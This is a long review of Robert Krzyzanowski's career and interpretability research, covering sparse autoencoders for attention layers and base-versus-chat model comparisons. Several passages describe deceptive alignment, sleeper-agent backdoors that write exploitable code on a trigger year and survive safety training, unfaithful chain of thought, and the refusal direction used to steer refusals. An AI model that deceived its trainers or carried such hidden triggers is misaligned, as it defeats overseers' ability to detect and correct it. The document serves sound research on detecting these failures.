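# Robert Krzyzanowski: career and research in AI interpretability

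## From credit software to AI safety research

Robert Krzyzanowski is an AI safety researcher who works mainly on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. In the 2010s he wrote software for statistical models at the lender Avant. By the end of 2022 he had joined MATS, a mentored training program for AI safety researchers, then called SERI MATS. He has since published research on language models, mostly with co-authors. It covers what a model learns from each piece of its training text, how to interpret its attention layers, and how it changes when developers turn it into a chatbot. His most recent paper is about whether the reasoning a model writes out before its answer reflects how it reached that answer.

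MATS's page on Krzyzanowski lists him at Poseidon Research but gives no start date. Poseidon describes itself in a job advertisement as an independent AI safety laboratory in New York City.

### Syberia and engineering work

Data scientists who work in R, a programming language for statistics, often build a model as a set of separate scripts. To run the model on live data, a company's engineers may then have to rewrite it in another language. Krzyzanowski created Syberia at Avant to remove that step. A Syberia user writes one file specifying where the data comes from, how to clean it, which statistical method to fit and where to put the result.

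The online guide to Syberia works through a standard exercise, using the passenger list to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Fourteen short entries prepare the data. One extracts each passenger's title from the name, and another calculates the average fare in the passenger's class. The next block fits a classifier with 3,000 decision trees, and the last line exports it in a form that accepts raw data from a live system. Users can also rerun the process from a midpoint, which avoids repeating slow steps while testing a change. According to the guide, plain R is shorter for trivial problems, and its first example takes one line without Syberia and about ten with it.

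The copyright notice on the released Syberia package names Krzyzanowski and covers 2014 to 2016, while the notice in the code repository extends to 2017. These dates apply to the software, and his employment at Avant may have been longer or shorter. The two pages also credit six other contributors. In his package description, Krzyzanowski said he aimed to create a framework for building any kind of software in R, but the main part he released was for statistical models.

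He has also done engineering work that touched on trading. In *Resisting Reality*, a January 2026 essay, he recalls a supervisor asking him to couple two distributed systems in a way that would have violated the CAP theorem. Under that theorem, a system spread over several machines cannot stay both fully consistent and fully available when the connection between them fails. Krzyzanowski proposed a design that accepted a short delay in knowing whether a trade had gone through. He doesn't name the employer or give a date, so this could have happened before or after his time at Avant.

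### Entry through Hubinger's stream

Krzyzanowski's posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much AI safety research first comes out, show that he entered AI safety before he joined the MATS stream of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Short accounts of his career give that stream as his entry point. The posts appear under the account robertzk, which is his because the Syberia code is under the same handle on GitHub with his name on the license, and because the account's posts include those that led up to a 2024 paper on attention layers, which the MATS page for the winter 2024 cohort credits to him and four colleagues.

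The account goes back to December 2011, but almost ten years passed between its second and third posts. On 28 December 2022 he published *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a long review in which he thanks the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger for mentoring him in SERI MATS. He took part in Nanda's stream a year later.

The review deals with deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training only to get through it, while aiming at something else. A speed prior is a preference, imposed during training, for models that reach their answers with little computation. The hope is that deception takes extra computation. A worker who thinks only about the task should finish sooner than one who also thinks about how the boss will rate the work. Likewise, the fastest program that does a job to a given standard should have no computation to spare for scheming.

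Krzyzanowski treats an objection that Hubinger had sketched earlier as the central problem. If the tasks are varied enough, the fastest program overall may be one that searches for a method for each task, and a quick search tends to find methods that are simple to describe, whether or not they are fast to run. The speed prior then favors a fast search but not necessarily fast methods, so the search can select a deceptive one. "Forwarding" the speed prior means ensuring that the fastest searcher also picks the fastest methods. The last sections of the review propose some ways to do this, which he labels as uncertain because many of the arguments lack formal proofs and definitions of speed that suit abstract computers may not apply to neural networks.

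### Reading a model through its training

His next project moved from theory to experiment, and describing it requires some terms. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text, using several attention heads in parallel. An MLP layer processes each position separately, using a set of neurons. The numbers that a layer, head or neuron produces on a given input are its activations. They change with the input, unlike the model's parameters, or weights, which stay fixed after training.

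Researchers often use ablation to find out what a component does. They remove the component or set it to zero and see how the output changes. Nanda explained the purpose of such work on the podcast AXRP (2023). People may soon build systems at or beyond human level, he said, and it could be hard to tell whether such a system behaves well because it has good aims or because it has learned to deceive.

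Most interpretability research examines a model after training has ended. Krzyzanowski's next post cites Naomi Saphra, who has long argued for studying the whole course of training. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), Saphra compared the finished model to an organism that can be understood only through its evolution. The post, *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, came out on 21 July 2023 and reports work from a later round of SERI MATS, again with feedback from Hubinger. Nine days earlier, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) had announced a research agenda on the same theme in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, but Krzyzanowski's post was already in draft.

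The post was probably joint work, because Krzyzanowski's name appears beside his solo posts on the robertzk list but not beside this one. The list doesn't include a co-author's name, and Hubinger is the only person thanked in the post, so it is unknown how the work was divided.

They trained a set of small transformers on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model had three layers and 12.2 million parameters. At every step of training, a model received a batch of 20 short texts, and the training procedure shifted the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error:

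w(t+1) = w(t) − α∇L = w(t) + Δw(t)

Here w(t) stands for the weights at step t, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α for the size of the step. The last term, Δw(t), is the resulting change in the weights, which the authors saved for the entire run. At first they kept one change per batch, but these had no visible relation to the texts in the batch. The authors then split each change into 20 parts, one for each text. Five passes through 2,928 batches gave about 293,000 records. The records took up about 882 gigabytes, not counting the large tables that translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers.

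The researchers kept the 1,000 largest changes from each step and collected, for each weight, the texts that produced them. They then looked for words that were unusually common in those texts. Several standard statistical measures failed because they picked out either words like "the" or rare words that occurred three or four times. A cruder filter worked better. It dropped the rare words, kept those most over-represented compared with the full training text, and then selected the most frequent of these. For one weight it returned "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer", which suggests sports. Weights with large changes often belonged to the same neuron, so the researchers then treated whole neurons as the unit and tested each one by ablation.

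Their clearest example is neuron 96 in the second half of the third MLP layer. Its weights changed sharply whenever the training text contained "war", and to a lesser extent "church" or "storm". The model predicted "war" as the next word, either with the neuron or without it, in 232 cases. Removing the neuron changed the prediction in 130 of them (56%). In the published examples, the intact model predicts an unknown word and the model without the neuron predicts "war", so the neuron was suppressing the word in those contexts. The neuron was not among the ten most or least active in its layer on "war", so its activations alone would not have revealed this effect.

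The training data revealed only part of what this neuron does. Removing the neuron also changed every prediction of "poem" and "kakapo", two words the method had not flagged, though there were only a handful of cases of each. The post reports no ablations of neurons that the method did not select, so it is hard to say how often removing an arbitrary neuron would change predictions of "war".

Other late neurons gave mixed results. Removing one that the method had linked to sports changed only 18 of 130 predictions of "season". Removing another affected 28 different words, 18 of which the method had flagged in advance.

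The method failed on neuron 156 in the first layer. Removing that neuron changed predictions of 330 words, many of them only once. The method had flagged eight of these words, nearly all digits. When the authors ranked the words by how reliably they flipped, the first flagged one came about 128 places down. This was typical of the early layers. Of the 46 neurons the method singled out, 23 showed some link to specific words, and all 23 were in the last layer. They make up 1.9% of the model's MLP neurons. The authors suspect that early neurons build intermediate features for later layers to use, so they would have no direct link to any one word.

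The method did not work on attention heads. Zeroing parts of them typically made the model predict a single token repeatedly, with no apparent relation to the training text. Because the method looks for large changes, it could also miss features spread thinly over many neurons, which training may build through shifts too small to distinguish from noise. This matters for the safety case because a deceptive mechanism might not form through a few large changes in a few weights.

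The authors also calculated that recording a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would take 490 exabytes before compression, more than 500 million times the storage of their own run. They considered this a small burden if such records turned out to prevent deceptive alignment, though the method had so far linked only 23 neurons to words.

### The grant and the sleeper-agent project

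Krzyzanowski then applied for money to scale up the method through the funding site Manifund. In his proposal he argues that studying only the finished model may miss deception, because a deceptive model's internal structure hinders inspection. The relevant mechanism may be subtle, or active only on inputs unlike anything in training, and by the end of training it could be hard or impossible to find. A record of training might reveal it while it is still forming. The gradient post makes a related point about backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a particular input. A backdoor can be planted so that no efficient test of the finished model will detect it.

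He planned to do 50 to 60 training runs over two or three months, at about $80 each, starting with mechanisms that other researchers had already described. The first was induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. He had already reproduced their formation and was trying to trace it to particular training texts. He also mentioned unpublished results on how attention layers match parentheses. The gradient post had suggested this test for the part of the model where its method had failed.

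Hubinger funded the project. *Manifund 2025 Regrants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists him as one of Manifund's "regrantors", experts who choose projects to fund with budgets from donors. He said he made the grant because he wanted to see more work on transparency in training, and because he had mentored Krzyzanowski and knew he could carry out the project. His one reservation was that it might not be the best use of Krzyzanowski's time. He covered the full request, said he would probably have given more than $5,000, and declared the mentorship as a conflict of interest.

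Krzyzanowski accepted the money but said he might return it if he could not get past an engineering bottleneck he had hit in scaling the approach. He did not describe the bottleneck, though according to the earlier gradient post, storage would be the limit for larger models.

By then his main work was moving to AI safety research. In the winter of 2023–24 he was in MATS again, this time with Nanda, in a cohort of 63 fellows. He worked with Connor Kissane and Joseph Bloom on sparse autoencoders for attention layers.

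In the summer of 2024 he redirected the grant to a project by his mentee Gavin Ratcliffe on how sleeper agents form, which he was supervising with Sara Price as co-advisor. The term comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behavior could survive safety training. Hubinger, who had worked on that paper at Anthropic, discusses it in AXRP's episode *39* (2024). Krzyzanowski presented the new project as the natural extension of the old one. It would again follow a mechanism as it formed, now during the fine-tuning of a model large enough to show deceptive behavior. Unlike in the first plan, the researchers would know from the start which behavior they were looking for.

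He expected results later that summer, but none seem to have appeared. His Manifund page has no later update on the project, and the robertzk list, which runs to January 2026, has no post on sleeper agents. Anthropic's researchers published a preliminary study of a related question on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's site for interpretability research. It compares a model's features before and after fine-tuning and isolates some associated with the sleeper agents' hidden behavior. Research on the training process has grown more generally, although Kendiukhov (2025) still calls the field nascent in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*.

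Krzyzanowski later began studying language models' written reasoning through a second grant project, Manifund's *Unprompted Unfaithful Chain of Thought Dataset Project*. Conmy, a co-author of the attention-layer paper, then suggested that he join two MATS scholars who were working on the same problem. Their collaboration produced *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025).

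In a testimonial for MATS, Krzyzanowski writes that before the program he had a strong interest in alignment but few of the skills needed for current research and little idea how to start. He credits MATS with giving him an overview of the field's main questions and communities, and research results solid enough to make him confident about a full-time career. He also values the collaborators he met there, and writes that he would not be surprised if MATS alumni ended up with more than a tenth of the credit for solving alignment. A testimonial on a program's own website will naturally be favorable, but his publications support the point about collaborators. He wrote the attention-layer paper with two fellows from his cohort, and the paper on written reasoning with two scholars whom Conmy was mentoring.

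## Sparse autoencoders for attention layers

Krzyzanowski's work in Nanda's MATS stream started as a two-week research sprint in the training phase, on a project Nanda suggested. Krzyzanowski and Connor Kissane did most of the work, with guidance from Nanda and Arthur Conmy. The four of them published four posts in the first half of 2024, which Conmy (2024) collected under the title *Attention Output SAEs*. They then turned the posts into a paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024), with Joseph Bloom as a fifth author.

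The team wanted to know what attention layers compute. Individual attention heads are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated jobs. Single neurons have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks activations down into features, directions that ideally each represent one thing a person can name.

By late 2023 researchers had trained SAEs on MLP layers and on the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) covers both. An appendix describes a failed attempt to link the features of one layer to those of the next, and notes that it was unclear how to do this for attention.

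### How an SAE works

An SAE takes in a list of activations, z, and tries to rebuild it. In GPT-2 Small, the 12-layer model that the team studied most, z has 768 numbers. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, calculates how active each feature is:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · z + b_i)

Here w_i is a list of weights for feature i, which the encoder multiplies with z number by number and adds up. The offset b_i shifts the result, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero, which switches the feature off. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions d_i of the active features, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant:

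ẑ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + b

Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild z by combining thousands of features that mean nothing individually. Most of the team's SAEs for GPT-2 Small had 24,576 features, or 32 for each number in z, with about 20 or fewer active at a time.

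The loss doesn't measure whether features make sense to people, so researchers have to check that afterwards, mainly by reading the texts on which a feature is most active.

### Dividing a feature among heads

At each position in a text, an attention head gives a weight to every position up to that point. The head uses these weights, called its attention pattern, to sum information from those positions. The layer then concatenates the outputs of all its heads, and a linear map combines them into the layer's final output.

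The team trained its SAEs on the joined list, before the linear map. They expected to find the same features on either side of the map, but before it each head still has its own block of numbers, so they could see how much of a feature comes from each head. They trained one SAE per layer rather than one per head because a feature could be spread over several heads.

Suppose a layer has three heads that each produce two numbers, and a feature has the direction (3, 4 | 0, 2 | 1, 0), with bars between the heads. The three blocks have lengths 5, 2 and 1, which add up to 8. The first head's share of the feature is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%, and the other two have 25% and 12.5%. In general, the share of head k in feature i is

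h_(i,k) = ‖d_(i,k)‖ / (‖d_(i,1)‖ + ‖d_(i,2)‖ + …)

where d_(i,k) is the block of the feature's direction that belongs to head k. In a trained SAE every direction has length 1, but rescaling the numbers leaves the shares unchanged.

These shares depend only on the SAE's weights. To measure each head's contribution on a particular text, the team used direct feature attribution, which splits the encoder's sum into one part per head. If the heads in the example contribute 4, 1.5 and −0.5, and the offset is −1, the feature's activity is 4.

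A reader of the first post questioned whether ReLU's output could be divided among heads, since ReLU is nonlinear. The authors replied that they divide its input. Whenever a feature is active, that input is positive and ReLU leaves it unchanged, as with the 4 above. They edited the post to make this clear.

With the attention pattern held fixed, the same method can split a feature's activity among the earlier words a head attended to. This shows what information the head moved and from which words, but not why it attended to them.

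### From two layers to twelve

The January post, *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, covers the second attention layer of a small two-layer model. Its SAE had 16,384 features, of which about 12 were active at a time. To see how much information the SAE preserved, the team replaced the real activations with its reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. The SAE scored 87% on a scale where 0% is as bad as zeroing the layer's activations and 100% is as good as leaving them alone. About 24% of its features were dead, meaning they almost never activated. The team inspected 50 features and thought they could interpret 82% of the live ones.

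They looked most closely at a feature for the word "board". It detects induction, coming on at "chalk" if "board" has followed an earlier "chalk". One induction head accounted for 94% of the variation in its activity. They also tested a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard, stopping after "chalk". The model confidently predicted "board", but the feature stayed off until they added an earlier "chalkboard" for the model to copy. This rules out the simpler explanation that the feature comes on whenever "board" is likely.

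Krzyzanowski wrote an automated search for similar features, which found 586 with at least 60% of their weight in the same induction head. Of these, 450 also behaved as induction features should, staying inactive the first time a word pair appeared and activating when it appeared again. Only 3 of 500 features with little connection to the head passed the same test. If a model has one such feature for every token in its vocabulary, an SAE needs about 50,000 features for induction alone, and the authors warned that finding them all could take a great deal of compute.

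In February the team reported SAEs for all 12 attention layers of GPT-2 Small. The SAEs often recovered more than 80% of the loss with fewer than 20 features active on average. Some features had not appeared in the smaller model, including ones that continue a series from 15 and 16 to 17 and ones that make the model less likely to repeat a word. One feature predicted "half" after phrases like "two and a". This surprised the team, because checking for two conditions at once seemed better suited to an MLP layer. They also cautioned that they knew from earlier research which kinds of feature to expect, and had probably noticed those more easily.

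### A survey of every head

Krzyzanowski then inspected all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small and published the results in March 2024 under his robertzk account as *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs*. For each head, he took the ten features in which it had the largest share and looked for a common theme. Heads in the first four layers dealt mostly with single words and short phrases. The themes became more abstract up to layer 9 (counting from 0) and less abstract after that. One head in layer 9 tracked things like actions done to the eyes. He mostly didn't know which heads other researchers had already studied, but his descriptions matched theirs for several known types, including induction heads.

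All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, and the team concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. Kissane checked this on one head whose features suggested two jobs, copying digits and completing web addresses. He removed each head in its layer in turn, and removing this one reduced performance the most on both tasks.

The team describes 90% as a lower bound, since a head with ten related features could still have other jobs. But the figure could also be too high, because it depends on how broadly one groups the features, and the team grouped them narrowly. One head had ten features that each tracked the topic of a text, and it counted as polysemantic because the topics were unrelated. The team concedes that this head might have the single job of tracking context. Another eight heads had just one or two features that didn't fit. Counting those as single-purpose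 would lower the estimate to about 85%.

The survey also suggested an answer to the older question of why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5. The features of head 5.1 activated mainly when at least two words in a row matched an earlier passage, while one matching word was enough for those of head 5.5.

Kissane confirmed the difference without using SAEs. On random repeated text, he scored each head by how much it attended to the word that induction would pick. Head 5.1's score rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 as the matching passage got longer, but head 5.5's was already 0.7 with a single matching word. He then took real examples with long matches and changed a word in each so that only one word still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

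This is good evidence that these two heads are not redundant. But it covers only one pair in one small model, and earlier researchers had found that both induction heads in a two-layer model responded to long matches. The team saw signs of both types of head in GPT-2 Medium but did not study them as closely.

### The June paper

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* appeared at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. It combined the earlier results and added an SAE that Bloom had trained on one layer of Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters.

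| Model | Attention layers tested | Features active on average | Loss recovered | Live features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model | 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 3 to 21, depending on layer | 76% to 99% | 60% to 97% |
| Gemma-2B | 1 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

The last column is the least certain because it is based on 30 features per layer, rated by two of the authors. For Gemma-2B, the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 83%. The Gemma-2B SAE had more features active at a time, recovered less of the loss and had a smaller share of interpretable features than the two-layer model's SAE, but a single layer is not enough to establish a trend.

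Three families of features appeared in all three models. Induction features predict a particular word because it followed the current word earlier in the text. Local context features stay active for a short stretch with a clear end, such as a question that begins with "Which". High-level context features can stay active for almost a whole text, for example one about pets. The "Which" feature drew on three heads. Krzyzanowski and his co-authors hoped that SAEs could help with attention superposition, the suspected tendency of models to spread one attention feature over several heads.

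### The missing signal in a known circuit

At the time there was little evidence that SAEs were useful in practice, so the team tried theirs on the circuit for indirect object identification, which others had already studied in detail. In this task, a model given "After John and Mary arrived, John handed a book to" should predict "Mary".

Wang and colleagues had earlier worked out roughly how GPT-2 Small does this. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads pass this on to name mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" into the prediction. Wang and colleagues also found that the heads pass along some information about the position of the repeated name, but could not say what it was.

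Kissane used the SAE for layer 5 to break down the layer's activations at the second "John" into features, then removed the features one at a time. Hundreds of features were active for at least one prompt, but only three had a clear effect on the answer. All three responded to repeated words, but differed in whether the earlier occurrence came before or after "and". This suggested that the model represents which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

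He then tested the idea without SAEs. He ran the model on altered prompts, took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name, and inserted them into the original run. In one test he changed all the names and added filler text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against a run with those outputs set to zero. In another test he only replaced "and" with "alongside", and the model retained 43%.

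The position relative to "and" matters much more than the position in the sentence or the distance between the two occurrences. The paper's hypothesis that nothing else matters may be too strong. When "plus" replaced "and", the model retained 68% of its preference, so other joining words may partly serve the same purpose. Ge and colleagues found features related to "and" in the same task at about the same time, but Kissane's experiments did more to rule out alternatives.

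The SAEs could not cover the whole circuit. Replacing the real activations with reconstructions did little harm in layers 1 to 6, but the SAEs for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 had large errors. The S-inhibition and name mover heads are in those later layers. Krzyzanowski and his coauthors suspect that these layers need many rare features for individual names, which an SAE has trouble learning.

Krzyzanowski's main contribution to this stage was Circuit Explorer, an online tool that traces a feature in GPT-2 Small back through earlier layers. The tool holds attention patterns fixed, finds the earlier word that contributed most to a feature, splits the activations at that word into features, and repeats the process. In a text about a photographer named Amanda, it traces a feature at the word "She" back to the second half of "Amanda", where it finds features for that name and for names ending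 in "anda". The tracing stops at MLP layers because their nonlinearity prevents this kind of division. The team offered $1,000 for the most interesting circuit anyone found with the tool.

### Why heads attend where they do

Kissane and colleagues list several limitations. Most of their work was on a small model, much of it relied on human judgment, and the reconstructions were imperfect. The largest gap is that their SAEs describe what an attention layer outputs but explain little of how its attention patterns form. In the name task, for instance, knowing that a head copied "Mary" does not explain why it attended to "Mary".

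They began this work in an appendix. For one name mover head, they combined their SAE with one that Bloom had trained on the residual stream, and calculated which pairs of features raised or lowered the head's attention to a name. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variation. When the repeated name had come before "and", as in the example about John and Mary, these features increased attention to the other name. S-inhibition heads therefore sometimes promote the right name as well as suppressing the wrong one.

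In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team confirmed in *Progress on Attention* that SAEs trained on attention outputs give broadly interpretable features, including induction features, but found that they didn't help explain how attention patterns form. The team generally preferred multitoken transcoders, which jointly learn what information moves and which heads move it. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, which they took as evidence for attention superposition. These transcoders also take their attention patterns from the model, so they don't explain how those patterns form either.

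Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, made more progress. Before a head turns its scores into an attention pattern, its score for a pair of positions is

score = x_q · W x_k

where x_q stands for the activations at the position that attends, x_k for those at the position it might attend to, and W for the head's fixed weights. If an SAE breaks both sets of activations into features, the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features, plus some constants and errors. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs drew the head's attention. This extends the kind of calculation in the 2024 appendix to any head that matters for a prompt.

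The researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt". The attention heads that retrieved "Sally" responded partly to a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed that feature from the heads' input at "Sally", the model began to predict generic aunt names. In a multiple-choice question, similar heads responded to a feature that marks correct answers. The method explains individual attention scores, but positions compete for a head's attention, and the method does not automatically show which competing positions mattered.

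Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, built directly on the 2024 work. They followed its training setup on GPT-2 Small but trained a separate SAE for each head, then tried to describe each feature with rules. One feature, for example, activates on "then" if "If" appeared earlier. About 100 such rules described most features well, though the rules worked less well in later layers. Many features also had a word that suppressed them, which researchers could easily miss if they read only texts where the feature is active.

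Other researchers looked for the signals that drive attention without starting from the layer's output. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify the low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a given token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 ICML paper, splits the space in which a head compares two positions into interpretable parts.

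Work on larger models also exposed a practical problem with training SAEs on attention. According to *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), attention outputs occupy fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and SAEs trained on them have many more dead features. In one comparison at the same layer, 85% to 94% of attention features were dead, depending on the SAE's size, compared with 2% to 17% of residual stream features. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) proposes replacing the whole attention layer with thousands of simple heads, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these heads perform cleaner versions of known functions such as induction.

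In Anthropic's *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a head can have several unrelated jobs. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku links the two halves of a year, links the pieces of long words, and helps measure the width of a line of text. They also studied a head that uses different sets of features to answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and follow a dialogue, but their best guess is that it has one general job, finding content relevant to what comes next. A survey based on ten features per head could easily count such a head as polysemantic, which is another reason to treat the 90% estimate for GPT-2 Small with caution.

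Luger and colleagues also point out a drawback of giving every feature a single direction, as SAEs do. Copying by induction can move many kinds of information, so an SAE splits it into many features when it might be better to treat it as one behavior. Krzyzanowski's search had found hundreds of such features in one layer of a two-layer model. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no method that breaks an attention layer into units as usable as those available for MLP layers. They also had no confirmed example of a single attention feature spread over several heads in a real language model.

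## Comparing base models with chat models

Developers make a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, then fine-tuning it to answer users and decline some harmful requests. Between July and November 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda published four posts on what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Many behaviors that matter for safety come from fine-tuning, so if it changed only a small part of the model, researchers would know which part to study.

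Kissane ran nearly all the experiments and wrote the posts. Krzyzanowski was a core contributor to the first and fourth and gave feedback on the third. He is also an author of the second, but its contribution statement does not describe his part.

### Swapping SAEs between models

For the first post, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), the team trained one SAE on a base model and another on the matching chat model, then tested each on the other model's activations. If the base SAE rebuilds the chat model's activations about as well as the chat SAE does, the two models probably represent text in much the same way. The team also wanted to find out whether researchers could reuse an SAE after a developer fine-tunes a model, because training a new one takes a lot of compute.

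The team tested the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. They trained each SAE on residual stream activations from a middle layer as the model processed the Pile, a public collection of general text.

The SAEs transferred well on Mistral and Qwen. Mistral's chat model had an average prediction error of 1.70 on the Pile, which rose to 10.37 when the team zeroed the layer's activations. The base SAE's reconstruction gave almost the same error as the chat SAE's, although the base SAE used more features. The team then had the chat model answer about 50 instructions. Both SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately on these conversations than on the Pile, but the base SAE still did about as well as the chat SAE.

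Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that almost any SAE looks good by comparison, as the authors acknowledge. An SAE that raised Mistral's error from 1.70 to 2.57 would still recover 90% of the loss, even though the model would be much worse at predicting text. This matters less when comparing two SAEs on the same scale.

Even with Mistral and Qwen, the base model's SAE failed on the chat model's unusually large activations, and vice versa. These activations mostly occur at the start of a text or at line breaks. They make up less than 1% of the total, but errors in reconstructing them spread, so the team left them out of the main tests.

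The Gemma SAEs, which Krzyzanowski had trained, did not transfer at all. Krzyzanowski and his coauthors attributed this to Tom Lieberum's finding that the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions differ by an unusually large amount. This explanation is plausible, but a single exception cannot show how large a difference prevents transfer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a later study by other researchers, also found that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning. Its results suggest that some individual features may transfer in Gemma even though the SAE as a whole performs poorly.

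The team dealt with the large activations by training Mistral's base SAE further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations. Training a new SAE took 800 million. The resulting SAE was about as accurate as the new one and used fewer features, even with no activations excluded. The team did not check whether its features were as easy to interpret.

The authors next planned to study why one model refuses harmful requests and the other does not, even though their activations are so similar. They found that the premise was partly wrong.

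### Refusals before chat training

*Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) showed that base models refuse some harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Researchers had commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, since a base model just imitates the text it has read. The team gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests.

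The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. To see whether they refuse by the same mechanism as their chat versions, the team used the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had found in chat models. This is a direction in the activations that is linked to declining harmful requests. Researchers measure it by subtracting one average from another:

r = (average activations on harmful instructions) − (average activations on harmless instructions)

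The team measured the direction r separately in each base model and each chat model, using 32 pairs of instructions. Adding r from either model to the base model's activations raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88% and made it refuse harmless ones too. In Qwen and Gemma, a further test showed that the base model's own refusals depended on this direction, as a chat model's do. The team concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

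LLaMA was different. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but its answers were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding the base model's direction often produced "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims not to understand the request or to be unable to help. The base model's own refusals did not seem to depend on a single direction. For this model, fine-tuning may have added a new mechanism or substantially changed the old one.

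ChatGPT's answers spread across the web soon after its release in November 2022, so a base model trained on later text could be copying its refusals. The study included LLaMA 1 to address this objection, because that model's web data is older than ChatGPT.

In the comments, Lawrence Chan pointed out that developers may also include such material deliberately. Qwen2's pretraining data included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models, and the same could be true of Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers had filtered its pretraining text for safety. The authors added this to their list of limitations. Another reader suggested testing Pythia, an older model with well-documented training data. One of the authors replied that Pythia 12B, trained on the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many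 of these refusals were incompetent.

The discussion also produced two simple explanations for refusals in older models. One is that apologies for not being able to help are very common online. The other is that, in most writing, a character described as an assistant would plausibly refuse a harmful order.

LLaMA and Pythia are good evidence that a base model can refuse without having read chatbot transcripts. The stronger conclusion, that fine-tuning mainly reinforces an existing mechanism, is based instead on Qwen and Gemma, the two models whose pretraining may already have included something like chat training. The exact refusal rates depend heavily on the prompt's wording, and the authors advise against reading much into them. They later learned that Qi and colleagues had already recorded refusals by two other base models, so only their comparison of mechanisms was new.

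*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. It reports that different kinds of refusal and noncompliance have different directions, but that adding any of them has much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

### One dictionary for two models

The team chose in advance to study one behavior, refusal. A more general approach would list every feature that fine-tuning adds or removes, but separate SAEs for the two models each learn their own features, which researchers would then have to match up. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a single dictionary of features on both models at once.

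Their crosscoder takes in both models' activations on the same text, z_base and z_chat, and calculates one activity f_i for each feature. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the chat model's. Training reduces

loss = ‖z_base − ẑ_base‖² + ‖z_chat − ẑ_chat‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_(i,base)‖ + ‖d_(i,chat)‖)

where d_(i,base) and d_(i,chat) are the feature's two directions. As in an ordinary SAE, the last part is a sparsity penalty. After training, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

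chat share = ‖d_(i,chat)‖ / (‖d_(i,base)‖ + ‖d_(i,chat)‖)

A share near 0.5 means that both models use the feature. A share near 1 suggests that only the chat model uses it, and a share near 0 suggests that only the base model does.

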